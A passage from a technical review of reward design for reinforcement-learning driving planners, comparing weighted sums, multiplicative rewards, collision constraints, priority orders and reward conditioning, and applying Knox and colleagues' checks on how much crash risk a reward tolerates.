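| Progress toward the goal, per step | 0.25 | 0 |
| Goal reached at the right speed and heading | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Goal reached with either one wrong | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Goal reached with both wrong | 3.3 | 0.033 |
| At-fault collision | −1.0 | −2.69 |
| Hitting the road edge | −0.9 | −2.42 |

The progress reward resembles potential-based shaping but does not follow its formula. If the potential is minus the distance $d$ to the goal, correct shaping would give $d-\gamma d'$ per step, where $d'$ is the new distance and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Qiu and colleagues use $d-1.01\,d'$, so a car that gets no closer receives a penalty instead of a small reward. They also divide by the car's speed and cap the result. Such a term could change the best policy if it stayed, which is a good reason to remove it. Penalties for deviating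 from the assigned speed and for poor alignment remain throughout.

The researchers tested the policy on 512 scenes from recorded German highway traffic. With the full training program, 96.3 percent of vehicles reached their goal without causing a collision with another vehicle. Without the curriculum, only 83.9 percent did, and the rate of hitting the road edge rose from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. However, the curriculum changed the reward weights and also made the training traffic denser and added lane changes. The researchers removed all of these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the changing reward weights contributed.

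Changing the reward during training can also make training unstable. Partly for this reason, Qiu and colleagues used a variant of PPO that limits updates more tightly. With ordinary PPO, the success rate was 91.9 percent.

If the guidance is already a potential, the designer can fade it out without losing the guarantee. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form for a weight that changes from $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}$ during a step:

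$$F=\gamma\,w_{k+1}\Phi(s')-w_k\Phi(s)$$

Multiplying the whole shaping reward by the current weight breaks the cancellation if the weight changes during an episode. If the weight changes only between episodes, the two forms are identical within each episode. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as Soft Actor-Critic, need extra care because their stored rewards may reflect earlier weights.

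Knox and colleagues propose starting training with a smaller collision penalty than the true reward's, which would be heavy enough for real roads, and gradually raising it to that value. New planners crash so often that they learn to stay parked if training starts with the full penalty.

The left turn shows how fast the penalty could rise. With the original speed term, a car that crashes with probability $p$ whenever it goes has an average return of $1.5-p(C+1)$, while waiting returns 0. Going is better only if

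$$C < \frac{1.5}{p}-1$$

If the planner crashes in 30 percent of its attempts, C has to stay below 4. At 10 percent the bound is 14, and at 1 percent it is 149. A designer could measure the crash rate during training and raise C as the rate falls, keeping it below the bound until C reaches its true value. If the planner stops improving before then, raising C further will teach it to wait, which is the correct behavior for a planner that is too dangerous to use.

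Knox and colleagues did not test the proposal. The highway curriculum raises the collision penalty in a similar way, but only by a factor of 2.69, far less than the left turn would need. The schedule also doesn't remove the variance problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described, because the full penalty takes effect when crashes have become rare.

### Tuning guidance for a parking maneuver

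Guidance that isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy usually needs tuning. Özkaya and Gauger (2026) automated this tuning for parallel parking in *Optimal Reward Shaping*. In their two-dimensional simulation, a car has to back into a space between two parked cars. The reward penalizes time, distance from the space, poor alignment, collisions and switching between forward, reverse and standing still. It also gives the car a bonus for entering the parking lane and for each step it spends there.

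A separate score from 0 to 100 measures the result. It is 0 after a collision and otherwise the product of measures of position, alignment and staying within the parking lane. An optimization program adjusted 11 reward parameters and three learning settings to raise this score, using at most 500 trials. Each trial trained a planner for 10 million steps and tested it on 1,000 parking attempts. Because the scoring method stayed fixed while the guidance changed, the procedure fits one of the exceptions Knox and colleagues make to their warning about trial-and-error design.

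Settings sampled across the permitted range averaged 26.7 points (another passage of the paper gives 34.4), and the best settings reached 95.6. Some badly tuned planners entered the parking lane and then jittered back and forth without straightening. The per-step bonus encourages this, because at the top of its range it can add up to 500 points over a 500-step episode. Others stayed on the road because the collision penalty outweighed everything they could gain by parking.

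The gap of nearly 70 points shows how sensitive this reward is to its weights, but it compares an average with the best result of a long search. Özkaya and Gauger conclude that designers must tune reward and learning settings together, but they did not tune either group alone, so their experiment can't show whether joint tuning is necessary. The parked cars also stood in the same places in every test, so the best weights might not suit a shorter space.

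## Combining the terms

The parking reward is a weighted sum of its terms, and how well the car parked depended heavily on the weights. A designer can also multiply terms, limit some of them, rank them by priority, or train a planner that accepts different reward weights afterward.

### Weighted sums

Most driving rewards are weighted sums:

$$r_t=\sum_k w_k\,r_{k,t}$$

Here $r_{k,t}$ is the value of term $k$ at step $t$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The average return of a weighted sum splits exactly into one part per term, so a designer can see how much progress added to a planner's return and how much collisions subtracted from it. If all weights are positive, no other policy does better than the best policy on one term without doing worse on another.

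The weights determine how much of one term the planner will trade for another. Suppose the collision penalty C in the left turn is 20. A crash then returns 21 less than a completed turn, so each extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the expected return by 0.21. Each step of hard acceleration lowers it by 0.01. The planner will therefore accept an extra percentage point of risk if this avoids 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds, of hard acceleration. Raising C to 200 makes the same added risk lower the expected return about ten times as much, but the planner would still accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk to avoid the same 22 steps.

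The reward of Think2Drive, as Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it, shows how cheap a crash can be in a published sum:

$$r=r_{\text{speed}}+r_{\text{travel}}+2\,p_{\text{deviation}}+0.5\,c_{\text{steer}}$$

The speed term is 1 when the car drives at its target speed, the travel term is the distance covered in meters, and the other two terms penalize steering and leaving the route. At 40 km/h, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, good driving yields a reward of about 2.1 per step. The penalty for a collision at that speed is 1 plus the speed in m/s, or about 12, which is roughly the reward for 0.6 seconds of good driving. The main deterrent to crashing is that it ends the episode, and with it all further reward.

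A weighted sum can also rank a sensible compromise below an extreme. Suppose a bold planner scores 1 for progress and 0 for safety, a timid one scores 0 and 1, and a moderate one scores 0.45 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, the moderate planner gets 0.45 and at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. This ranking is correct if only averages matter, since alternating between the bold and timid planners would give 0.5 on both measures, but half the drives would be reckless. Multiplying the two scores for each drive instead gives 0 for the bold and timid planners and about 0.2 for the moderate one.

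A weighted sum suits outcomes that people trade off against each other, such as comfort and travel time. If the sum includes collisions, the collision weight implies a trade-off against the other terms, and the designer has to be willing to defend it.

### Products and early endings

Jaeger and colleagues multiply instead of adding. The reward of their planner CaRL is

$$r_t = RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

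where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in this step, each $p_{i,t}$ is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a terminal penalty charged when certain violations end the episode. In CARLA, the factors are:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the lane center, outside intersections | 1 at the center, falling to 0 at the lane marking |
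| Speeding | 1 at the limit, falling to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Collision forecast within one second | 0.5 |
| Exceeding $n$ of six comfort limits | $1-0.5\,n/6$ |

If a car drives 4 km/h too fast, is a quarter of the way from the lane center to the marking, and exceeds two comfort limits, it gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.83, or about 31 percent, of the normal reward for that stretch of road.

Six events end the episode: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 meters from the route, and staying at or below 0.1 m/s for 90 seconds. The terminal penalty is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other four.

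The design follows three principles. First, the total reward is finite because route completion stops at 100 percent, so a car can't collect reward forever as Roach did at traffic lights. Second, the reward specifies what to do, not how, which excludes target speeds from hand-written rules. Third, the policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the benchmark's driving score.

The formula also lets a planner break a minor rule for a good reason. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane on a one-kilometer route, and passing it means driving 20 meters in the oncoming lane. The car earns nothing for those 20 meters and so loses 2 points, but it can then earn the points for the rest of the route, which it would miss if it stayed behind the van.

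The second and third principles hold only in part. The lane-center factor is guidance, although Jaeger and colleagues include it to convey what lane markings are for. A perfect drive is best under both the reward and the driving score, but the two can rank imperfect drives differently. Suppose one car runs a red light halfway through the route but finishes it, and another gets stuck after 60 percent of the route without a violation. Under the older CARLA rules, the first scores 70 and the second 60. Under the training reward, the first gets 49, because its episode ends at the light, and the second gets 60.

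The return lost in a crash also depends on how much of the route remains. Without discounting, a crash after a tenth of the route forfeits 90 points and incurs a penalty of 1, while a crash two points before the end loses 3 in all. A larger terminal penalty would reduce this difference in relative terms, but Jaeger and colleagues keep it small so that a new planner still gains by driving. With $T=1$, even a drive that crashes after 2 percent of the route earns more than standing still.

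A factor of zero causes a different problem early in training. If the policy can't yet avoid a violation that sets the factor to zero, it never receives a reward for progress. This is why the comfort factor never falls below 0.5.

Products work poorly when the car has nothing left to multiply. nuPlan's simulations last 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner, and planners trained on the product alone drove aggressively for quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus for nuPlan:

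$$r_t^*=(1-s)\,r_t+\frac{100\,s}{N}$$

With $s=0.6$ and $N=150$ steps, a car earns 0.4 per step just for avoiding the events that end an episode. The total is still at most 100, but 60 of those points no longer depend on progress.

They also tried a reward that combines progress with time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, using the weights from nuPlan's score. A parked car satisfies every term except progress, so it gets 11/16 of the maximum, or 69 percent. This version did worse in CARLA but better on nuPlan, where the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver and can't avoid driving.

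### The PDM score

The Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, combines a product with a weighted sum. It is the main measure in the benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, built from recorded driving. A simulated car follows the planner's proposed trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula as

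$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying in the drivable area, $TTC$ for time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), only $EP$ is continuous. The other scores are 0 or 1, except that $NC$ can also be ½, which *MORE* (2026) explains as a softer penalty for hitting a static object. $EP$ measures progress relative to a safe upper bound that a rule-based planner estimates for the same scene.

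*Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that one failed check outside the fraction makes the whole score zero, whereas the terms inside it can compensate for each other. The formula penalizes a dangerously small gap as much as making no progress at all. A comfortable trajectory with full progress that fails the time-to-collision check scores 7/12, or 0.58. A trajectory that stays still when it could have moved gets the same score, because it passes the time-to-collision and comfort checks but earns nothing for progress.

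An extended version adds checks for driving direction and traffic lights to the product, and lane keeping and two comfort measures to the average. It also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. This prevents penalties for sensible exceptions and map errors, but it also leaves violations unpenalized when the human driver committed them by mistake.

A product of reward terms measures only what its designer included. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fork where the navigation command is to merge right. A trajectory that safely continues straight still gets a high PDM score because the formula doesn't include the command. They add one score for following the command and another for legality, which is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. They also found that the comfort score is almost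 always 1 in their data, so it hardly helps distinguish good trajectories from bad ones.

Like a fixed collision penalty, all-or-nothing checks do not measure how badly a trajectory fails, so a planner whose trajectories all fail cannot tell which was closer to safe. Multiplying the terms therefore works best when the planner can already pass most of the checks, or when the factors fall gradually, as CaRL's speeding factor does.

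### Limits on collisions

Termination makes a crash costly, but neither a sum nor a product lets a designer state directly how many crashes are acceptable. A constraint does. Let $G$ be the return without any collision penalty, $N$ the number of collisions in a drive and $d$ the highest acceptable average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[N]\le d$$

The usual way to train for this is to attach a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the collisions:

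$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[N]-d\big)$$

The training algorithm changes the policy to raise $L$, treating $\lambda$ as an ordinary collision penalty. After each batch of driving, it compares the measured collision rate $\hat N$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat N-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves. For the left turn, let the limit be one crash in 100 turns, with $\eta=100$ and a current price of 20. If a batch of 1,000 turns contains 30 crashes, the price rises by 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) to 22. If the next batch contains 6 crashes, the price falls to 21.6. The algorithm thus finds C, and the designer only chooses the acceptable rate, which is easier to discuss with a regulator or the public than a penalty of 22.

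The limit applies to the average across drives, so a single drive can exceed it. Suppose a planner making the left turn can either go, which leads to a crash in 3 percent of attempts, or wait, which is safe. Going returns 1.47 on average before the collision penalty, so the planner always goes if the penalty is below 49 and always waits if it is above 49. The best way to meet the 1 percent limit is to go in a third of the drives and wait in the rest. The fleet then averages exactly 1 percent, but each car that goes takes three times the permitted risk.

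More realistic planners can concentrate risk in the same way. If one turn in ten takes place in rain, crash rates of 0.5 percent on dry roads and 5.5 percent on wet roads also average 1 percent. The training algorithm will allow more crashes wherever doing so allows the most progress. A designer can set separate limits for rain, darkness or turns with pedestrians, but each limit needs its own penalty weight and enough crashes to adjust that weight. Protecting every drive requires a component that checks individual actions, such as the trajectory optimizer that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues placed below their learned policy.

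The variance problem also affects very strict limits. With a limit of one crash in a million turns and batches of 10,000 turns, a planner that exactly meets the limit has no crash in 99 percent of its batches. The collision penalty drops slightly after each of these batches, even though the planner has not become safer, and rises by 99 times as much after a batch with one crash. A smaller $\eta$ smooths these changes, but the penalty then responds more slowly if the planner becomes dangerous.

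A constraint is the natural choice when someone can specify an acceptable collision rate and the simulator produces enough crashes to measure it. It doesn't force a dangerous planner to drive better, because the planner can meet any collision limit by keeping the car parked.

### Priority orders

Another way to keep comfort rewards from offsetting crash penalties is to rank the objectives. A lexicographic order compares two options on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break a tie.

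Learned predictions almost never tie exactly. If safety comes first and a planner predicts a crash probability of 0.0010 for waiting and 0.0011 for going, it waits, however much progress it gives up. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used thresholds. Their planner learns a separate value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective $i$, which predicts how well that objective will turn out if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Starting from all available actions, it filters them one objective at a time:

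$$A_i=\Big\{a\in A_{i-1}:\ \min\big(Q_i(s,a),\tau_i\big)=\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}}\min\big(Q_i(s,a'),\tau_i\big)\Big\}$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of actions that remain after objective $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold at which that objective counts as satisfied. All actions that reach the threshold tie, and the next objective decides among them. If no action reaches it, only the best one remains.

In the left turn, the threshold for safety might be a crash probability of 1 percent:

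| Action | Predicted crash probability | Predicted chance of completing the turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 3% | 97% | removed by the safety threshold |
| Creep forward | 0.8% | 90% | chosen |
| Wait | 0.1% | 70% | passes the threshold, but completes fewer turns |

This threshold applies at every decision, unlike a limit on average risk, so a planner can't offset a 3 percent risk at one decision by being more careful at others. But the decision still depends on accurate predictions, and the planner will go if it underestimates that risk by slightly more than two percentage points.

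*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) introduced rulebooks, which extend the idea to many rules. Each rule scores a whole trajectory by how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for no violation. The designer ranks the rules but can leave some pairs unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranking rule.

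Ranking the rules lets one give way to another, which Abouelazm and colleagues found missing from published rewards. A car may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision if the collision rule ranks higher. But a ranking can be too rigid. If the rule about lane markings ranks above arriving, the car stays behind a parked van forever, and if it ranks below, the car crosses the marking whenever that saves a second. The designer has to write the exception into the rule, for example by counting a crossing as a violation only when the lane ahead is free.

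A rulebook also doesn't provide the single number per step that PPO needs as a reward, and if some rules are unranked, it may not rank either of two trajectories above the other. Very different weights, such as 10,000 for collisions and 1 for comfort, can reproduce a ranking of finished trajectories if the violations are bounded. This fails when outcomes are uncertain, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision then has the same expected penalty as one certain unit of discomfort. Large weights also reintroduce the variance caused by rare penalties.

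Priorities are easier to use once a drive is over, because outcomes such as "completed" or "two vehicles crashed" often tie. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, rank several attempts at the same driving task by

$$U=(c,\ -n_{\text{harm}},\ -t_{\text{arr}})$$

where $c$ is 1 if the car completes the task in time without colliding or leaving the road, $n_{\text{harm}}$ is the number of other vehicles that collide or leave the road, and $t_{\text{arr}}$ is the arrival time. Completion comes first, so on this ranking alone, an attempt that succeeded by making another car crash would beat a harmless failure. The researchers therefore reject any attempt in which another vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it would not have done so under the original driving, or does so earlier. This limit applies to every accepted attempt and not just to their average.

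### Choosing the weights after training

All these structures require the designer to settle the numbers before training. Reward conditioning postpones part of that choice. The reward is a weighted sum, but each simulated driver $n$ gets its own random weights at the start of an episode, and the policy receives them as an extra input. In the notation of Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*,

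$$R_t^{(n)}=\sum_k w_k^{(n)}\,r_t^{(k)},\qquad w_k^{(n)}\sim\mathcal U\big(w_k^{\min},w_k^{\max}\big)$$

where $\mathcal U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely. A driver with a small collision weight earns more by taking risks, and one with a large weight earns more by being careful. Since a single network controls them all and observes the weights, it learns to drive differently for different weights. After training, the designer can enter any setting from the range without training again.

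Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built the best-known example, Gigaflow, at Apple and described it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Its policy receives 12 such parameters. The table shows the main ones, with the cautious setting the researchers chose for a long test after training.

| Parameter | Range in training | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
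| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lane alignment | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Lane centering | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Driving in reverse | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |

The reward for reaching a goal is always 1. The policy observes only its own driver's reward weights, so it can't determine whether an approaching car will stop at a red light. It has to deal with cautious drivers, drivers who run lights and a few who drive against the traffic. Randomizing vehicle size and handling lets the same network also control trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

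Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In that time, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in worlds with up to 150 road users. This cost less than $8,000, or under $5 per million kilometers. To concentrate on informative steps, the algorithm discarded the roughly 80 percent whose advantage was close to zero, which more than doubled training speed.

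Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of their recorded drives:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded drives, has no overall score, so the researchers made one from progress, collisions and leaving the road. The CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations. The researchers reviewed all 15 of the policy's collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and attributed none to its driving. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and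 two from other vehicles running red lights.

With the cautious setting, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometers in self-play before colliding or leaving the road, more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The comparison favors the policy because all other vehicles in its test were equally cautious copies of itself, and because the researchers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' handling and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others.

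One study ran 200 random parameter settings through nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting trajectories to find out which parameters affect driving most. A preference for the left or right side of the lane explained the most variation, followed by the goal distance, lane centering and comfort. The collision weight was not among the top six, perhaps because a skilled driver rarely needs to crash to make progress in these scenes, even when the penalty for crashing is low.

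Each setting is still a weighted sum, so a driver can gain from a violation that brings enough progress. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds for this reason. With their discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of a goal reward by about 3 percent, while waiting a minute would reduce it by 18 percent. A driver with a red-light weight of 0.1 would gain by running a one-minute light but not a 10-second one.

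Random sampling also makes extreme settings rare. The cautious setting puts five parameters at the top of their ranges, and only one driver in 100,000 has all five in the top tenth. Gigaflow simulates up to 5.76 million drivers at once, so it still trains dozens of such drivers at any time, but a smaller project might have almost none.

Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective but point out that designers must still choose ranges for the weights instead of the weights themselves. The approach doesn't guarantee good driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, planners trained with a very similar reward scored 29 and 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. The weights alone can't explain the gap, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, none of it on CARLA's maps.

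Later systems use the method in the same two stages. Xiong and colleagues trained a conditioned policy on 2.4 billion kilometers of self-play in 96 hours, then used it to teach a second network to drive from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) randomizes the weights in training, then fixes them at a single "careful-driver" setting for use.

CounterPlay uses the other settings to repair that single style. Most failures of a well-trained planner are timeouts, in which it keeps yielding and never finds a gap. When this happens, the simulator returns to an earlier moment, chosen from the critic's predictions, and the same policy tries again in five styles from cautious to aggressive. CounterPlay uses the priority order to pick the best acceptable attempt, confirms it in a second run with new random choices, and then trains the policy to drive that way under its normal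 setting. CounterPlay achieved the best scores on Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark in all eight kinds of traffic, with only 1 percent as many training steps as the original self-play.

### Choosing a structure

Designers can combine these structures, as the PDM score does by placing a weighted average inside a product. The table compares them separately.

| Structure | What it guarantees | How it fails | When to choose it |
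|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The return splits exactly into one part per term | Enough speed or comfort pays for extra crash risk | People really do exchange the outcomes for one another |
| Product with termination | A zero factor cancels the positive reward, and a terminated drive earns nothing more | Failures look alike, and a crash near the destination costs little | There is one main goal, and a beginner can keep most factors above zero |
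| Limit on average collisions | If training succeeds, the average stays within the limit | Single drives can exceed it, and rare crashes make the price unstable | Somebody can name an acceptable rate, and crashes are common enough to measure |
| Priority order | Lower objectives never outweigh a higher one that is below its threshold | Without thresholds or ties, lower objectives hardly ever count | The ranking is clear, or the drives are already finished |
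| Reward conditioning | The weights stay adjustable after training, but safety gets no extra guarantee | Each setting is still a weighted sum, and rare settings get little training | Simulation is cheap and the preferred driving style is still open |

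## Checking the reward before training

Whichever structure the designer chooses, the finished reward assigns a return to every possible drive. Before training, the designer can write down a few drives, add up their rewards by hand and check whether the resulting ranking makes sense. Two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues developed work this way. One compares drives whose ranking nobody would dispute, and the other calculates how much crash risk the reward allows.

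### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one where the car stays parked. They presume that everyone concerned would prefer the second, so a reward function that gives the crash a higher return is wrong.

In the left turn, the crash returns 0.5 − C and waiting returns 0, so the crash scores higher whenever C is below 0.5. With C = 1, the crash returns −0.5, so the reward passes the check. Like Knox's, these sums leave out discounting, because the check concerns the task the designer has set, not the training method. With a discount factor of 0.99, C would have to exceed about 0.65 for the reward to pass.

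The result also depends on which crash the designer picks. Suppose the car misses the turn, drives straight on at the speed limit and crashes after 199 steps. It collects 1.99 from the speed term, so with C = 1 its return is 0.99, well above that of the car that waited. To rule out every crash of this kind, C must be about 2, or about 6 if the episode lasts 60 seconds. The designer should therefore test the crash with the highest return, which usually comes late in the drive.

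The same method works for any two drives where one is obviously better. The left-turn reward gives a return of 1.5 for completing the turn and 2.0 for driving past it, so it fails this test for any value of C.

Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes by starting with a drive that includes some undesirable behavior, changing it just enough to remove that behavior, and comparing the two returns. They propose this for behavior seen in trained planners, but a designer can also try it on imagined drives. In the Tartu simulator, comparing the returns for waiting at a red light and driving around the stop line would have exposed that loophole before training, if someone had thought of the maneuver.

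### The indifference point

A reward can pass the first check and still make reckless driving worthwhile. Suppose a planner crashes with probability $p$ whenever it drives. Its average return is $(1-p)\,G_{\text{success}}+p\,G_{\text{crash}}$, and this equals the return for staying parked when

$$p^*=\frac{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

This probability is the indifference point. A planner gets a higher return by driving if it crashes less often than $p^*$, and by staying parked if it crashes more often. Knox and colleagues point out that people make a similar judgment when they decide not to drive in a storm.

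With C = 1, the indifference point for the left turn is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75 percent. A planner that crashes in 74 of every 100 turns still has a higher average return than one that waits. For other values of C, the formula becomes 1.5 / (C + 1):

| C | Indifference point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 15,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in a million |

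Whether one crash in a million turns is strict enough depends on which human crash rate it is compared with. At a speed limit of 50 km/h, the path through this turn is about 70 meters long, so one crash in a million turns is one crash per 70,000 km of turning. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for American drivers in general and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco. Matching the national rate would require a C of about 17 million, but that is a harsh standard for this turn, which is riskier per meter than most driving.

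The indifference point does not predict how often a trained planner will crash. Even with C = 1, cutting the crash rate from 10 to 1 percent raises the average return from 1.30 to 1.48, so training still favors the safer planner. The size of C matters most when driving safely means giving up other reward, for example when fog hides the oncoming traffic and the only safe choice is to abandon the turn. In that case, with C = 1, turning gives the higher expected return even if a crash is more likely than not.

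### What the older rewards allowed

Knox and colleagues applied both checks to the ten papers from 2017 to 2020 that they had studied closely. Nine provided enough information, and in seven of those, crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked. They expected a similar share of the other papers in their review to fail, based on reading the rewards in those papers.

The second check also found flaws in the two rewards that had passed the first. To compare them with human drivers, the researchers converted each indifference point into kilometers per crash. They counted the successful drives per crash, added half a drive for the one that ended in the crash, and multiplied by the route length. For example, an indifference point of 1 percent on a 2 km route gives 99.5 × 2 = 199 km per crash.

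They compared these distances with estimates for American drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least often per kilometer, and those aged 16 and 17, who crash most often. They made a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming that a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk by 37. None of the nine rewards required a planner to drive more safely than the drunk teenagers. Under the strictest reward, a planner could crash about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers and still get a higher return than a parked car.

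The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every contact, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game. Neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

### Large penalties and cars that stay parked

The usual argument for small penalties is that large ones stop the planner from learning. A new planner crashes often, so with a large C it correctly learns not to drive and then gets no practice.

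Knox and colleagues reply that designers should treat this as a training problem. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use temporary guidance such as a gradually rising collision penalty. The task doesn't change as the planner improves, so Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward shouldn't either. Their reply is sound in principle but untested, and it doesn't address the variance that a rare, very large penalty causes.

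*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) offers some evidence for the objection. It trained a policy to recover from a skid while avoiding a collision, and the policy succeeded in 81.8 percent of tests. Raising the safety weight to 1.2, the highest value tried, lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. Each policy drove only 100 test episodes, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

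A larger penalty may also fail to produce the caution the designer wants. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a robot to move past pillars with collision penalties of 0.2, 5 and 10, using ten policies for each value. Raising the penalty widened the gap between robot and pillars only partially and unreliably. A continuous term based on an artificial potential field, a standard way of steering robots around obstacles, produced a safety margin in every training run. The likely reason is that even a large collision penalty doesn't depend on how closely the robot passes a pillar it misses.

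The Tartu planners in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* had random penalty weights between 0 and 1. Drivers with a very low weight on leaving the road did so more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that even a modest penalty is enough to prevent drivers from hitting the road edge because they gain little from it. Of the collisions, 49 percent involved at least one driver with a collision weight (C) below 0.1, although only about 19 percent of random pairs should include such a driver.

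A penalty that works in training can therefore be far too small to reflect how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues propose finding the true value by measuring every outcome in money. American government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation's figure was equivalent to $11.6 million per life.

Suppose a reward of 1 in the left turn is worth 10 cents to the passengers, and one crash in 200 kills somebody. Deaths alone then cost an average of $58,000 per crash, which gives a C of 580,000 and an indifference point of about 1 in 390,000. Injuries and damage would raise C further. The two assumptions are illustrative, but the result is much closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

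### The checks on newer rewards

The Tartu reward passes the comparison with a parked car. The researchers tested their planners with all penalty weights at their maximum, so C = 1. A car that reaches all eight waypoints gets 8 × 0.25 = 2. A car that reaches four and then hits another vehicle at 10 m/s gets 1 − (1 + 0.1 × 10) = −1, less than the 0 it would get for staying parked. The indifference point is a crash probability of 2/3. These totals leave out the small rewards for moving and lane position, which add at most about 0.2 over a 40-second episode.

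The reward still fails the check when a car crashes late and at low speed. A car that reaches seven waypoints and then crashes at 5 m/s gets 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25. In training, half the drivers also have a C below 0.5, and a collision doesn't end their drive. Such a driver can hit another vehicle at 10 m/s, still collect all eight waypoints and finish with a return above 1. The researchers wanted some careless drivers in the traffic, so this ranking is deliberate for those settings.

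Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA reward for CaRL clearly fails the first check, because it gives 100 for completing the route and subtracts only 1 for a collision. An otherwise perfect drive that ends in a crash halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car gets 0. Even a certain crash scores higher than parking, so there is no indifference point. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to pass the first check, and it would have to be about 100 million to put the indifference point at a crash probability of one in a million.

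The progress CaRL would lose discourages it from crashing, but discounting makes that loss much smaller than 50 points. Training uses a discount factor of 0.99 with ten steps per second. On a one-kilometer training route, at the planner's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, the car gains about 0.046 points per step. Even if the route never ended, future progress would therefore be worth only about 4.6 points at any moment. The collision penalty of 1 thus contributes more to the deterrent than the undiscounted sums suggest.

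The survival bonus in the nuPlan version reverses the ranking. A car that stands still now gets 60, provided nothing hits it in a way that counts as a collision. A car that crashes halfway through both the route and the 15 seconds gets 0.4 × 49 from progress and 30 from the bonus, for a total of 49.6.

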